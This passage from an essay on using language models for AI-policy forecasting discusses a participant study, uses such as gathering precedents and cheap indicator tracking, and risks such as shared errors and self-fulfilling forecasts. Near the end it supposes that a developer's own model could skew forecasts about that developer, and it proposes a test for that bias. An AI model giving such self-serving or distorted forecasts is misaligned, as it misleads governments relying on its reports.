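The simplest explanation is that most participants knew little about the questions, so even a flawed number from a stronger model was better than their own guess. Experienced strategists might gain less, or lose accuracy if the model's advice led them to discount something they knew. The control group also had a different model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a better assistant. The 12-point gap between good and bad advice is only weak evidence that base rates help, because the experiment had just six questions.

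The researchers found no consistent sign that the assistants made participants' forecasts too alike. That is reassuring, but the study involved 991 people in separate conversations. Forecasts might still become too alike if every ministry and laboratory consulted the same two or three models for years.

### What to use them for

The safest use of a language model here is to collect precedents. It can list 40 possible parallels for an AI treaty in a minute, and a person who knows the history can discard the poor ones. Someone still has to look up how each remaining case ended.

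Models also make it affordable to *track many short-range indicators*. Alexander paid $8 for FutureSearch's system to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It returned 7% in five minutes. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. At $8 each, 100 forecasts a week would cost about $42,000 a year. A government could ask whether particular bills will leave committee, whether China will publish rules on incident reporting, or whether a model will pass a given security test by spring. Most of these questions would resolve within months, so the government would soon know how far to trust the system on each subject.

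A third use is checking one's own analogies. An official who is sure that AI is like nuclear weapons can ask a model for the biggest differences between the two and for a technology that makes a better comparison. The official should describe the situation neutrally in the prompt. This can help even if the model forecasts poorly, as long as it suggests something the official had not considered.

### What could go wrong

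Shared errors are the most serious problem for governments that want a second opinion. If three agencies ask three systems built on the same model, the systems' agreement adds very little evidence that they are right. Using models from different companies helps, but those models were trained on much of the same history, and they may all have learned that Congress rarely acts or that arms races end in treaties.

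A persuasive but wrong parallel is hard to notice. In *ForeSci*, agents supplied more evidence but did not make much better choices, and readers who judge an answer by its sources will trust it too much. Asking the model for a probability both before and after it lists its precedents is a partial safeguard. If a comparison with 1963, for example, moves the forecast by 20 percentage points, someone should check whether the causes match before acting on the forecast.

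Forecasts can also affect what they predict. If funders read that a treaty has a 1% chance and stop paying for work on verification, the treaty becomes less likely, and the forecast looks more accurate than it was.

Finally, many strategic questions are about the companies that make the models. A government might ask a Claude model whether Congress will restrict Anthropic, or a GPT model whether OpenAI will delay a release. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and a developer's own model fails that standard. Its forecasts might be too favourable to the developer, or too unfavourable if it was trained to avoid favouritism.

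Nobody seems to have measured whether either bias exists, although the test would take little work. Researchers could give a few hundred resolved questions about AI companies and regulation to models from several developers, then check whether each model's errors lean in one direction on questions involving its own developer. Until then, a forecast about an AI company should come from at least one model that the company did not build.
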